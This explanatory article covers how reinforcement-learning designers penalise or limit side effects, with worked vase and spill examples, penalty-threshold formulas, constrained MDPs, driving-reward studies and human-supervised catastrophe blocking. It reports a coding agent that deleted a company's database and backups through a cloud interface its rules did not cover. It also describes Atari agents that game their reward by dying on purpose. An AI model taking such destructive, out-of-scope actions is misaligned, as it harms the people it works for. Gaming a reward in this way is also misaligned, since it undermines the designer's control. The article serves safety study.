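# Penalising side effects in reward functions without modelling their causes

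## What does it mean to penalise a side effect rather than forbid its causes?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and the designer decides what earns it. A side effect is a change that the system causes but that its task did not require. Researchers mostly use the term for changes that people would object to, such as a robot breaking something on its way across a room or a program deleting files while it repairs others. A designer can discourage such changes by subtracting from the reward whenever they happen. To do this, the designer has to know that the outcome is bad, but does not have to work out beforehand every action that could cause it.

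### A robot, a box and a vase

The usual illustration comes from the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path.

The robot is the agent. The state is everything relevant about the room at one moment, which here means where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. At each step the agent takes an action, such as moving one square to the left, and the room enters a new state. Doing nothing for a step also counts as an action, called the no-op. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number for each step, here 10 for delivering the box and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Training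 adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the random outcomes. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return.

Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying each one by a factor, written γ, once for every step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, the straight route through the vase takes four steps, and the detour takes six. Delivery is then worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56, by the straight route and 10 × 0.9⁶, or 5.31, by the detour. Nothing in the reward function depends on the vase, so the optimal policy is to walk through it.

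More training does not help, because the robot has already found the best policy for its reward function. Amodei and colleagues class side effects as accidents caused by a wrong objective, which occur "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task (1.25 in the example).

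### Three ways to keep the vase whole

The designer could write a list of forbidden actions, starting with "do not step onto the square where the vase stands". That rule stops the robot from walking into the vase, but the robot can still hit it with a corner of the box, bump the table under it, or push a chair into the table. To complete the list, the designer would have to know every action that can break the vase in every state of the room.

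Present systems have the same gap. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, in nine seconds. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in April 2026. By its own account, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, its rules forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the deletion went through the cloud provider's interface instead. The provider later recovered the data.

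A hard constraint on the outcome rules out any policy that leads to a broken vase, however high its return. The designer no longer has to list the causes, but the agent, or software that supervises it, must be able to tell before each action whether the vase is at risk. The designer also has to be sure that no gain could justify the loss. Where every route carries some small chance of an accident, no policy satisfies an absolute constraint except perhaps standing still, so the designer has to decide how much risk to allow.

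An outcome penalty leaves every policy available but lowers the return of those that cause the side effect. Suppose the reward function subtracts 2 when the vase breaks. If it breaks two steps into the episode, discounting shrinks the penalty to 1.62, and the return from the straight route falls from 6.56 to 4.94. The detour's return is still 5.31, so the optimal policy now takes the detour. The same penalty applies if the corner of the box or the shoved chair breaks the vase, because the penalty depends only on the vase. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm propagates the penalty back to the earlier actions that led to the breakage.

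The designer here needs a way to detect a broken vase and a rough idea of how bad one is, in the same units as the task reward. But Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that the side effect and the task may have no common unit. In their example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, and the designer has to compare the time taken to push the box with the cost of cleaning the rug.

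| Method | What the designer must know | When the vase breaks in a way nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden actions | Every action that can break the vase, in every state | The list does not cover it |
| Hard constraint | That a broken vase is never acceptable, or at what risk it is | The constraint fails, because the prediction behind it failed |
| Outcome penalty | How to detect a broken vase, and roughly how bad it is | The agent loses reward, and in training its policy shifts away from that cause |

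An agent that learns only from experience has to break some vases, real or simulated, before the penalty affects what it does. The designer has not told it which actions break vases, so it has to learn this from the breakages.

### Vases and omelettes

So far, designers have named the bad outcome they want to avoid. They would also like protection against outcomes they haven't named, and an obvious candidate is a rule against irreversible changes, such as breaking a vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with this rule using two examples. In the first, an agent has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs.

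Both agents do something irreversible by default. The first breaks a vase, which is a side effect it could avoid by taking a little longer to reach its goal. The second has to break eggs, but this is an intended effect because the person asked for an omelette.

A hard constraint against making the starting state unreachable forbids the agent from breaking eggs for an omelette as well as from breaking a vase, no matter how large the reward. Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. "Never break this vase" is workable, and it still lets the agent break eggs. A constraint on a whole category of change is too rigid because people will want some of the changes it forbids.

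They therefore put the restriction into the reward. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d

where r is the task reward, d is a number for how far the world has moved from some state chosen for comparison, and β is the penalty weight, which sets how much that movement counts against the task. Choosing the comparison state and the formula for d is most of the difficulty, but the omelette needs only a crude version. Let the agent lose 2, once, for any irreversible change. The robot with the box still goes round the vase, since the shortcut gains it 1.25 and costs it 1.62. The cook, leaving discounting aside, earns 10 for the omelette and loses 2 for the eggs, which leaves 8, while a cook that stands idle earns nothing. The omelette gets made.

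The penalty separates the two cases only because much of the task reward depends on the eggs and very little on the vase. The calculation doesn't identify the eggs as intended. If the detour were twelve steps long instead of six, it would be worth only 2.82, compared with 4.94 for the route through the vase, and the robot would break the vase.

Sometimes an agent should cause a side effect. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that knocking over a vase is acceptable to save someone's life, but knocking over an inhabited building is not. An agent can respect that difference only if it has some measure of what each thing is worth relative to its goal. A side effect may also be acceptable when much less is at stake. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that if the robot needed ten times as long to go round the rug, its owner might prefer a dirty rug.

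They also distinguish avoidable side effects, where some policy completes the task without the harm, from unavoidable ones, where none does. If the only way to the door leads over the rug, a strict constraint stops the robot. In one constraint-based method they review, the agent stops operating when it finds that the side effects are unavoidable. A penalised agent can carry on, and if the penalty grows with the amount of dirt, the agent has a reason to take the route that dirties the rug least. However, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid a side effect. A designer who wants the vase never to break has to choose a penalty that no task reward can outweigh, which is close to using a constraint.

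### Where the problem came from

The difficulty of listing everything is older than reinforcement learning. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program needs a description of both what each action changes and what it leaves alone, because "the robot moves the box" does not logically imply that the vase is still whole or that the walls are still white. The frame problem is that, with n actions and m facts about the world, the programmer may have to write up to n × m statements, nearly all of them to specify that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

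Krakovna and colleagues relate side effects to the frame problem, as do Amodei and colleagues in a cautious footnote. The two problems seem alike because, just as the programmer of 1969 could not list everything that an action leaves unchanged, the designer of a reward function cannot list everything that the agent ought to leave unchanged. But the frame problem concerns what a program can infer, and even an agent that predicts perfectly that the vase will break has no reason to prevent this unless its reward depends on the vase.

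*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made side effects a research topic under that name, though others had already discussed "low impact agents" informally. Amodei and colleagues listed avoiding negative side effects first among five practical problems about accidents. They argued for tackling the problem in general rather than leaving it to each system's designer, because side effects are similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated test environments, included one modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban. Researchers can use it to check whether an agent avoids an irreversible move that its reward function does not account for.

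### Two kinds of ignorance

In the original vase passage, Amodei and colleagues describe two problems. The first is a vase the designer is worried about in advance, and the designer can always give a negative reward for knocking it over. They then ask what happens if there are too many kinds of "vase" to identify and penalise one by one, such as an electrical socket the robot might short out or a wall it might damage.

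In the first case, the designer knows which outcome is bad but not what could cause it. The PocketOS deletion is an example. Anyone at the company could have said that losing the production database would be a disaster, but the rules didn't cover the particular way it happened. An outcome penalty suits this case because the designer only has to specify the outcome, not its causes. Developers of language-model agents now penalise data loss in training.

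In the second case the designer has no list of bad outcomes, or knows that the list is incomplete. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Penalties for scratched furniture and broken vases, however large, would have made no difference, because an outcome penalty applies only to outcomes someone has specified, and nobody had specified this one.

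Researchers have tried two main ways around this. One is a general side-effect penalty, which penalises the agent for changing the world too much, whatever the change. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects are likely to be negative on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that, because this claim is only about averages, the penalty can also fall on changes that people would welcome. Their agent instead starts with no knowledge of what people mind and learns what to penalise from feedback it gathers once it is at work.

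## How does a penalty discourage causes that nobody identified, and how large must it be?

A designer who can name a bad outcome but not its causes can penalise the outcome itself. The value an agent gives an action includes the gains and losses it expects later, so the penalty lowers the value of actions it expects to lead to the outcome, whether or not the designer had thought of them. The designer still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

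### From the spill back to the drain

The calculation rests on the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For an agent that takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′, the equation is

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, is the return the agent can expect if it acts optimally afterwards. E stands for the average over everything that might happen next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each value depends on the values one step later, so the calculation can start at the end of a task and work backwards.

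Suppose a robot has to bring the liquid in a tank to a machine. It receives a reward of 10 for delivery and loses 1 for each step, and the discount factor γ is 1, so later rewards count in full. The robot can drain the tank into an open bucket and take a three-step route. Draining leaves the floor wet, which gives the robot a 0.2 chance of slipping and spilling part of its load. If that happens, it still delivers the rest and receives the full 10. Alternatively, it can carry the liquid in the closed tank, which takes six steps and never causes a spill.

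Without a penalty, draining is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and carrying is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the optimal policy drains the tank. Suppose the designer subtracts 30 for a spill. The value just before the handover is 10 − 1 = 9. Crossing the wet floor subtracts 1 for the step and an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 for the risk of a spill, so the value before crossing is 9 − 1 − 6 = 2. Draining the tank subtracts another 1, so the value before draining is 2 − 1 = 1.

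| What the robot is about to do | Value without a penalty | Value with a spill penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the liquid | 9 | 9 |
| Cross the wet floor | 8 | 2 |
| Drain the tank | 7 | 1 |
| Set off with the closed tank | 4 | 4 |

The designer penalises only the spill, but the penalty lowers the values of crossing a wet floor and draining the tank by 6 each. The robot now does better by carrying the liquid, even though no rule mentions the drain or the floor.

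The loss also reaches further back, and shrinks as the link to the spill gets weaker. If some earlier action, such as opening a leaky valve, wetted the floor only half the time, it would lose 3 in value instead of 6. Over a whole episode in which a spill can happen at most once, a policy is worth

G − p · P

where G is its expected task return, p is the penalty and P is the probability that the policy leads to a spill. P includes every path to a spill, foreseen or not. The agent has to get at this probability somehow, from spills it has experienced or from a model that predicts them, but the designer doesn't.

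Some states are harmless in themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. A car moving too fast towards a pedestrian has not hit anyone, but past a certain point it will, however hard it brakes. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such states irrecoverable. Their method requires the engineer to specify only the violations, such as the collision, and not the irrecoverable states, because identifying those "would require knowledge of the system dynamics". They prove that if the penalty for a violation is large enough, any action that leads into an irrecoverable state has a lower value than any safe action available. The proof covers deterministic environments in which the violation follows within a fixed number of steps.

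### The smallest penalty that changes the policy

At a penalty of p, draining the tank is worth 7 − 0.2p and carrying it is worth 4. The robot switches to carrying when 7 − 0.2p is less than 4, so p has to exceed 3 / 0.2, or 15. In general, suppose a risky policy has the task return G₁ and leads to the harm with probability P₁, while a careful one has G₂ and P₂. The careful policy is better when

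p > (G₁ − G₂) / (P₁ − P₂)

The penalty must exceed the task return that the agent gives up, divided by the fall in the probability of harm.

Rare accidents need large penalties because of the division. If the robot slipped on the wet floor once in a thousand deliveries, the designer would need a penalty of more than 3,000 to make it take the long way round. Any risk in the careful policy also raises the threshold. If carrying the closed tank led to a spill one time in ten, it would lower the probability of a spill by only 0.1, and the threshold would double to 30.

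The formula gives the penalty needed to change the policy, which may differ from the size of the harm. Suppose that having to mop up a spill is a loss of 10, in the same units as the delivery. Draining the tank is then worth 7 − 2 = 5 after counting the average loss from spills, and the robot should drain it. A designer who raised the penalty to 16 to stop the spills would give up 3 per delivery to avoid an average loss of 2. If the designer knows the size of the harm, the penalty should equal it, and some harm will remain. The threshold matters when the designer has already decided that the harm should stop.

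To use the formula, the designer must know the task returns and the probabilities, which usually means knowing a good deal about the causes. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that is large enough whatever the task turns out to be. They study tasks in which an accident ends the episode, and their penalty has the size

(R_max − R_min) · D / C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards the agent can get in one step. D is the largest expected number of steps before the agent reaches an end of any kind. C, the "controllability", is the smallest difference that a choice between two policies makes to the probability of ending safely. The numerator is the most reward an agent could have at stake, and the denominator is a difference in probability, so this is the threshold formula for the worst case. With the numbers from the wet floor, it gives 10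 × 6 / 0.2 = 300, many times the penalty required for this one delivery. As C approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, because the agent's choices hardly affect whether the accident happens.

In one of their examples, an agent does better by causing harm even though the harm itself earns no reward. Each step carries a penalty of 1, a safe goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that also ends the episode is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the optimal policy is to enter it immediately, since that ends the episode soonest. Raising that penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice. The penalty must be larger still if the second step towards the goal sometimes fails, because the agent then has to wait and incurs further step penalties. Most designers penalise time, which can give an agent a reason to cause an accident.

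In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' method, the designer specifies which states are unsafe but doesn't have to calculate D and C. The agent records the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. The penalty then grows as the agent discovers how much it has to gain.

### Harm that arrives late

Discounting shrinks a penalty with every step between the action and the harm. At γ = 0.9, a penalty twenty steps after the action keeps 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its size. If the water stood on the floor for twenty steps before anyone slipped on it, a spill penalty of 30 would count as 3.6 when the robot decides whether to drain the tank, and the 0.2 chance would reduce that to 0.7. To restore the original weight, the designer would have to multiply the penalty by about eight. At γ = 0.99, the penalty keeps 82%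 of its size over twenty steps, but only 13% over two hundred.

Thomas and colleagues build the delay into their condition on the penalty. In their version an agent that commits a violation stays in the unsafe state and loses C at every step from then on, and C has to satisfy

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here H is the maximum number of steps between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. The unsafe action earns the maximum reward, r_max, for H steps and then loses C on every step after that, while the safe action earns the minimum reward, r_min, on every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed 1.9 if the violation follows within ten steps, and 7.2 if it can take twenty.

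*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) obtains a similar result for a single penalty on failure. It shows that some finite penalty is enough to make every optimal policy avoid failure wherever the agent can, provided that failure, once inevitable, comes within a bounded time. The penalty the proof requires grows exponentially with the ratio of that time to the agent's effective planning horizon, which its discounting sets, so it can be extremely large when the agent is short-sighted and failure is slow to arrive.

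A designer can respond by raising γ, which makes learning harder in many tasks, or by enlarging the penalty, which has its own drawbacks. The designer could also penalise something that comes sooner, such as a wet floor, but would then need to know that wet floors lead to spills, which means listing causes again.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accepted

The threshold formula can also be solved for the risk that an agent will accept, given the penalty and the gain. With a spill penalty of 30 and a gain of 3 from the short route, the robot drains the tank whenever the chance of a spill is below 3 / 30, or 0.1. Every penalty implies such a threshold for a given gain, even if the designer has never calculated it.

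For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and closely examined the reward functions in ten of them, mostly with the help of the original researchers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return from three imaginary trips, in which the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked.

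Anyone would rather leave the car parked than have it set out and crash halfway, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before it did better to stay parked. They looked for the probability q of a successful trip at which

G(parked) = q · G(success) + (1 − q) · G(crash)

Suppose the return is 0 for staying parked, 10 for completing a ten-kilometre trip and −90 for a crash. At q = 0.9, the average return from driving is 9 − 9 = 0, the same as for staying parked. The car then completes nine trips for every crash, and if the crash happens halfway through a tenth trip, it drives 95 kilometres per crash. Under this reward function, driving would therefore be better than staying parked even for a car that crashed every 100 kilometres.

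They compared the results with estimates for human drivers in the United States, based on collisions reported to the police. Their very low standard was a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they estimated by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable. These figures are rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. But even a tenfold error in the human estimate would not change the conclusion.

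The way researchers chose the numbers partly explains this. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the agent drove. A collision penalty chosen this way reflects what helped one learning algorithm to learn, and nobody has to ask how many collisions it would permit.

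Many of the same reward functions also penalised causes. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded the agent for particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty on changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Their advice, condensed from two standard textbooks, is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

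Knox and colleagues also suggest using money as a common unit for harm and task performance, since designers otherwise lack one. Government agencies already put a price on small risks of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a "value of statistical life" of $11.6 million, which prices a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone at $11.60. A trip that carries this risk would have to be worth more than $11.60 to somebody to justify it. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a self-driving car on such a reward.

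Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) took up their criticisms and found that autonomous driving researchers still paid too little attention to reward design.

### Penalties that stop the agent from working

In theory, a large penalty does no harm. Massiani and colleagues prove that every penalty above their threshold gives the same optimal behaviour, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty. But their proof assumes that the agent can avoid failure with certainty and has already found an optimal policy. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that is still learning, and one defence of the lenient driving rewards is that a heavy collision penalty teaches a beginner not to drive.

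Suppose the closed tank also leaks once in a hundred deliveries, and the robot can refuse the job and score 0. Carrying then scores 4 − 0.01p on average. This beats draining once p exceeds 3 / 0.19, or about 16, but it falls below zero when p exceeds 400, and the robot then does best by refusing the job.

A robot that is still learning will refuse the task at a much lower penalty. Suppose that at first it spills half its loads by either route. Draining is then worth 7 − 0.5p and carrying 4 − 0.5p, so at any penalty above 14 it does better to refuse. If it refuses, it gets no practice, and its spill rate never falls to one in a hundred. In this example no fixed penalty suits the whole of training, because the penalty must be below 14 at first and above 16 once the robot is skilled.

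Knox and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a car correctly learns that it is not yet safe enough to drive and so stays still. They don't think this justifies keeping the penalty low permanently. The designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it as the driving improves, until the penalty reflects the real harm.

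Even when the agent does not give up, a large penalty can slow its learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal on a small grid containing a square of lava, with a quarter of its moves replaced by random ones. They varied the penalty for the lava from 0 to 5. With small penalties the trained agent ended up in the lava more often, and with large ones it took longer to learn. Massiani and colleagues add that very large penalties can also hinder exploration and cause numerical problems, so they recommend the smallest penalty that suffices.

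Several moderate penalties can add up to an oversized one. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a small language model to write social-media posts and penalised it for copying the prompt, repeating itself and several other faults. They report that the penalties together outweighed the reward for a good post, and that the model fell back on echoing simple, familiar text, including its own instructions. They then cut the penalties by more than half. Their figures don't support a rule about size, because they give the total as 0.85 both before and after the cut. The result comes from one very small model, but it fits the theory, since anything ambitious risked several penalties and echoing seemed to risk fewer.

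### Setting a limit and letting training find the price

A designer may find it easier to say how many spills are tolerable than how large the penalty for each should be. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for safety research, came with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and trips pay well enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and have the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets it.

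The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent's task, with its states, actions, probabilities and rewards. The constrained kind has, besides the reward, a cost that the designer wants to keep below a limit. The problem is to find the policy π that has

the highest J_R(π) for which J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected task return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. If each spill has a cost of 1, J_C is the average number of spills per delivery.

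The standard way to solve this is to combine the two parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, which can't be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, the policy that makes L largest is the one an agent would learn from the reward r − λ · c, where c is the cost at each step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) accordingly treats the multiplier as a penalty weight in an ordinary reward function. The difference is that the designer doesn't choose it. After each round of training, the procedure sets

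λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d))

with a small step size η. While the agent exceeds the limit, λ rises, and when the agent is safely below it, λ falls.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot tolerates 0.05 spills per delivery and sets η to 10. At λ = 0 the robot drains the tank and spills 0.2 times per delivery, which is 0.15 too many, so λ rises by 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. After ten such rounds λ is 15. Slightly above 15, the robot switches to the closed tank and spills nothing, so λ falls by 0.5 a round until the robot drains the tank again. From then on λ stays around 15, the robot drains the tank in one round out of four, and spills average 0.05 per delivery.

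The multiplier has settled at the threshold, 3 / 0.2 = 15, without anyone calculating it beforehand. It also measures how much return the limit gives up. Allowing one more spill per hundred deliveries would raise the average return by 15 × 0.01 = 0.15, and the designer can reconsider the limit if that gain seems too large or too small.

But for the first ten rounds the robot spilled at four times the permitted rate. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) gives as its main objection to the method that, at any moment in training, the multiplier may still be low enough to favour an unsafe policy. Raising the multiplier faster is not a simple fix, because the policy needs time to respond. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), the policy learns quickly while the multiplier rises slowly. One advantage of the slow rise is that the agent receives small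 penalties early in training and larger ones later, much as Knox and colleagues recommend. This approach suits training in simulation, where early spills do no harm.

### What a limit can do that a price cannot

Even after training has found the right multiplier, a designer cannot, in general, replace the limit with a fixed penalty of that size. With a penalty below 15, the robot always drains the tank and spills 0.2 times per delivery. Above 15, it never drains the tank. At exactly 15, both routes and any mixture of them are worth 4, so the agent has no reason to choose the mixture that meets the limit.

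The best policy within the limit drains the tank at random on a quarter of deliveries, which gives an average task return of 4.75, compared with 4 for always carrying. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that with a single reward function, there is always an optimal policy that makes a definite choice in every state, whereas the best policy under a limit may have to randomise. The post compares this with rock, paper, scissors. If an opponent plays each move a third of the time, every reply does equally well on average, but only a random one leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. The post also concedes that randomising is hard to defend to the people affected. If somebody slipped, for example, a company would have to explain why its robot took the risky route that day.

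Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks in which the designer tolerates some risk. A fixed penalty often can't enforce a limit such as harm in at most one delivery in twenty. If the designer tolerates no risk and the agent can avoid the harm, any penalty above the threshold gives the right policy.

The same difficulty arises outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in deep learning when a requirement must be met. Their simplest example minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Whatever fixed weight they put on sin x, the best x lies at one end of the range, where sin x either breaks the limit or stays needlessly far below it. The Lagrange method found the right point at every limit they tried, once they damped the multiplier's swings.

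They also object to the labour of choosing a penalty weight. The weight has no meaning by itself, so researchers have to train a model, see what it does, and try again. In one of their experiments, at least half of a network's parameters had to be set to zero. Finding an acceptable penalty took seven full training runs, but a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. A limit is also in units that people understand, and it is easier to carry over from one system to another.

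Their last objection concerns accountability. If a developer has promised that a language model will give no unsafe answers, lowering the penalty so that it gives a few in return for being more helpful looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from zero to a few is visibly a change of policy. Outsiders can also check the model against the limit. Researchers working on automated driving have begun to use limits. *CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies constrained reinforcement learning to keeping a car in its lane, a task for which earlier researchers combined the objectives with fixed weights.

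Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue for a penalty rather than a limit, because a designer who sets a limit has to specify a cost function as well as a reward function, and the cost function can be just as hard to get right. On a simulated robot task in which a collision ended the episode, they compared their learned penalty with two constrained methods whose limit they had set to zero. They report that the constrained methods often violated the limit, while their own agents learned to avoid the hazards. This contradicts the case for limits less than it seems to, because in theory a penalty is sufficient when the limit is zero.

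Ramirez and colleagues themselves prefer penalties for anything that is a matter of degree. A limit gives the agent no credit for doing better than it requires. Once the robot is below 0.05 spills per delivery, the multiplier falls, and the robot has no incentive to reach 0.01, even if that would take only a moment's extra care. With a fixed penalty per spill, the robot would gain from every spill it avoided and accept more spills on days when the delivery was worth more, which is probably what the floor's owner wants.

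## Who has to model the causes if the designer does not?

A designer who penalises or limits an outcome doesn't have to work out what leads to it, but the agent then needs that knowledge. It has to come from either a model that predicts the outcome or training data in which the outcome occurs. If the agent has neither for a harmful action, no penalty, however large, will affect that action.

### Predicting the harm or meeting it

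A planning agent has a model of its environment that gives the probability of each next state after each action. It uses the model to compare possible courses of action and picks the one with the highest expected return. Suppose a delivery van can take a short road over a bridge or a longer road round a lake, and the designer penalises crashes. If the van's model includes ice forming on the bridge in frost and vans skidding on ice, the planner avoids the bridge on frosty nights even before any van has crashed. But if the bridge is dry in the model at every temperature, the planner predicts no crashes on either road, so increasing the penalty doesn't change its choice.

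*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) compares the planner's advantage to that of chemists, who avoid certain chemicals that no human has ever been exposed to. An agent might likewise explore only the safe parts of its environment, build a good model there, and use it to work out which actions would be catastrophic.

A model-free agent learns the value of each action directly from the rewards that follow it. Saunders and colleagues point out that, without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

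This is a serious problem when the harm is rare. If a crash has a chance of 1 in 10,000 per episode, the first one comes after 10,000 episodes on average. The chance of seeing none in 10,000 episodes is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and after 30,000 episodes it is still 5%. Until the first crash, the agent receives the same rewards as it would with no penalty. To estimate the crash rate to within about a tenth, it needs around a hundred crashes, which means a million episodes. The risk still matters at this rate, because a company that makes a million deliveries a year would have a hundred crashes a year.

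### Penalties that the agent forgets

Even an agent that experiences the harm may not learn to avoid it completely. Saunders and colleagues trained agents on Atari video games and defined certain events as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In one setup, a human first blocked the catastrophic actions. The agent was then free to take them but received a penalty each time. In Pong the penalty exceeded the most reward an agent could get in a whole game, so it was large enough by the reasoning about thresholds. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but kept causing them at a low, steady rate.

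To find out why, they measured how often trained Pong agents attempted a catastrophe while a safeguard blocked them. Agents that kept learning attempted one in about 1.2% of episodes. Making them always choose their most probable action didn't help. Switching learning off instead cut the rate to 0.3%, and making both changes cut it to zero. Continued learning was apparently making the agents forget to avoid catastrophes. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

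*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had described how an agent can forget to avoid catastrophes. A neural network that learns values trains on a sample of the agent's experience. Once the agent avoids catastrophes, they become a vanishing share of that sample, and later updates overwrite what the network had learned from them. A self-driving car trained this way would have to hit a few pedestrians periodically to retain what it had learned about avoiding them.

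Lipton and colleagues train a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps. Half of each training batch comes from a permanent store of states that came before past catastrophes. When the agent enters a state s, it loses λ · F(s), where F(s) is the predicted probability of catastrophe and λ sets the scale, so it is penalised for approaching danger as well as for the harm itself. They found that the prediction window has to be long enough for the agent to turn back, because with a short window F is high only in states from which the catastrophe is already inevitable.

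They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy visits danger states with probability at most ε, the fear lowers the agent's average return by at most λε. But the fear model also learns from catastrophes. It helps the agent learn more from a few of them, but doesn't remove the need for the first. Researchers have continued to work on learned fear, for example in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025).

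### Simulators and human overseers

An agent can also learn from accidents in simulation, where they harm nobody, but then the builder of the simulator has to model the causes. A van trained in a simulator without ice learns nothing about ice, however many times it crashes. Saunders and colleagues add that people are especially hard to simulate, because they change their behaviour in response to the agent, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

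Developers can also train the simulator on recorded experience, as a learned world model. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) reports that such models predict well in familiar conditions, but their internal variables often correspond poorly to the actual causes, which limits them in unfamiliar conditions. They also depend on what was recorded, so if the records include no crash on ice, the learned simulator may have the same gap as an agent trained directly on those records.

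A human overseer can also supply causal knowledge. In the main experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours of training, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones, and gave the agent a penalty for each attempt. A program called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over permanently. No catastrophe occurred in Pong or Space Invaders. The overseer only had to recognise when a catastrophe was imminent, because the researchers had chosen catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. An overseer has to understand the game much better when the fatal mistake comes hundreds of frames before the catastrophe.

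The third game, Road Runner, went less well. Agents can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level, and Saunders and colleagues had classed such deaths as catastrophic. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent began moving along the top of the screen to a corner and waiting there to be killed. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Spending twenty minutes correcting mislabelled examples cut the death rate twentyfold, to 0.0001 per frame.

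Rarity also makes oversight expensive. The human time required is roughly

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only one observation in about 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days.

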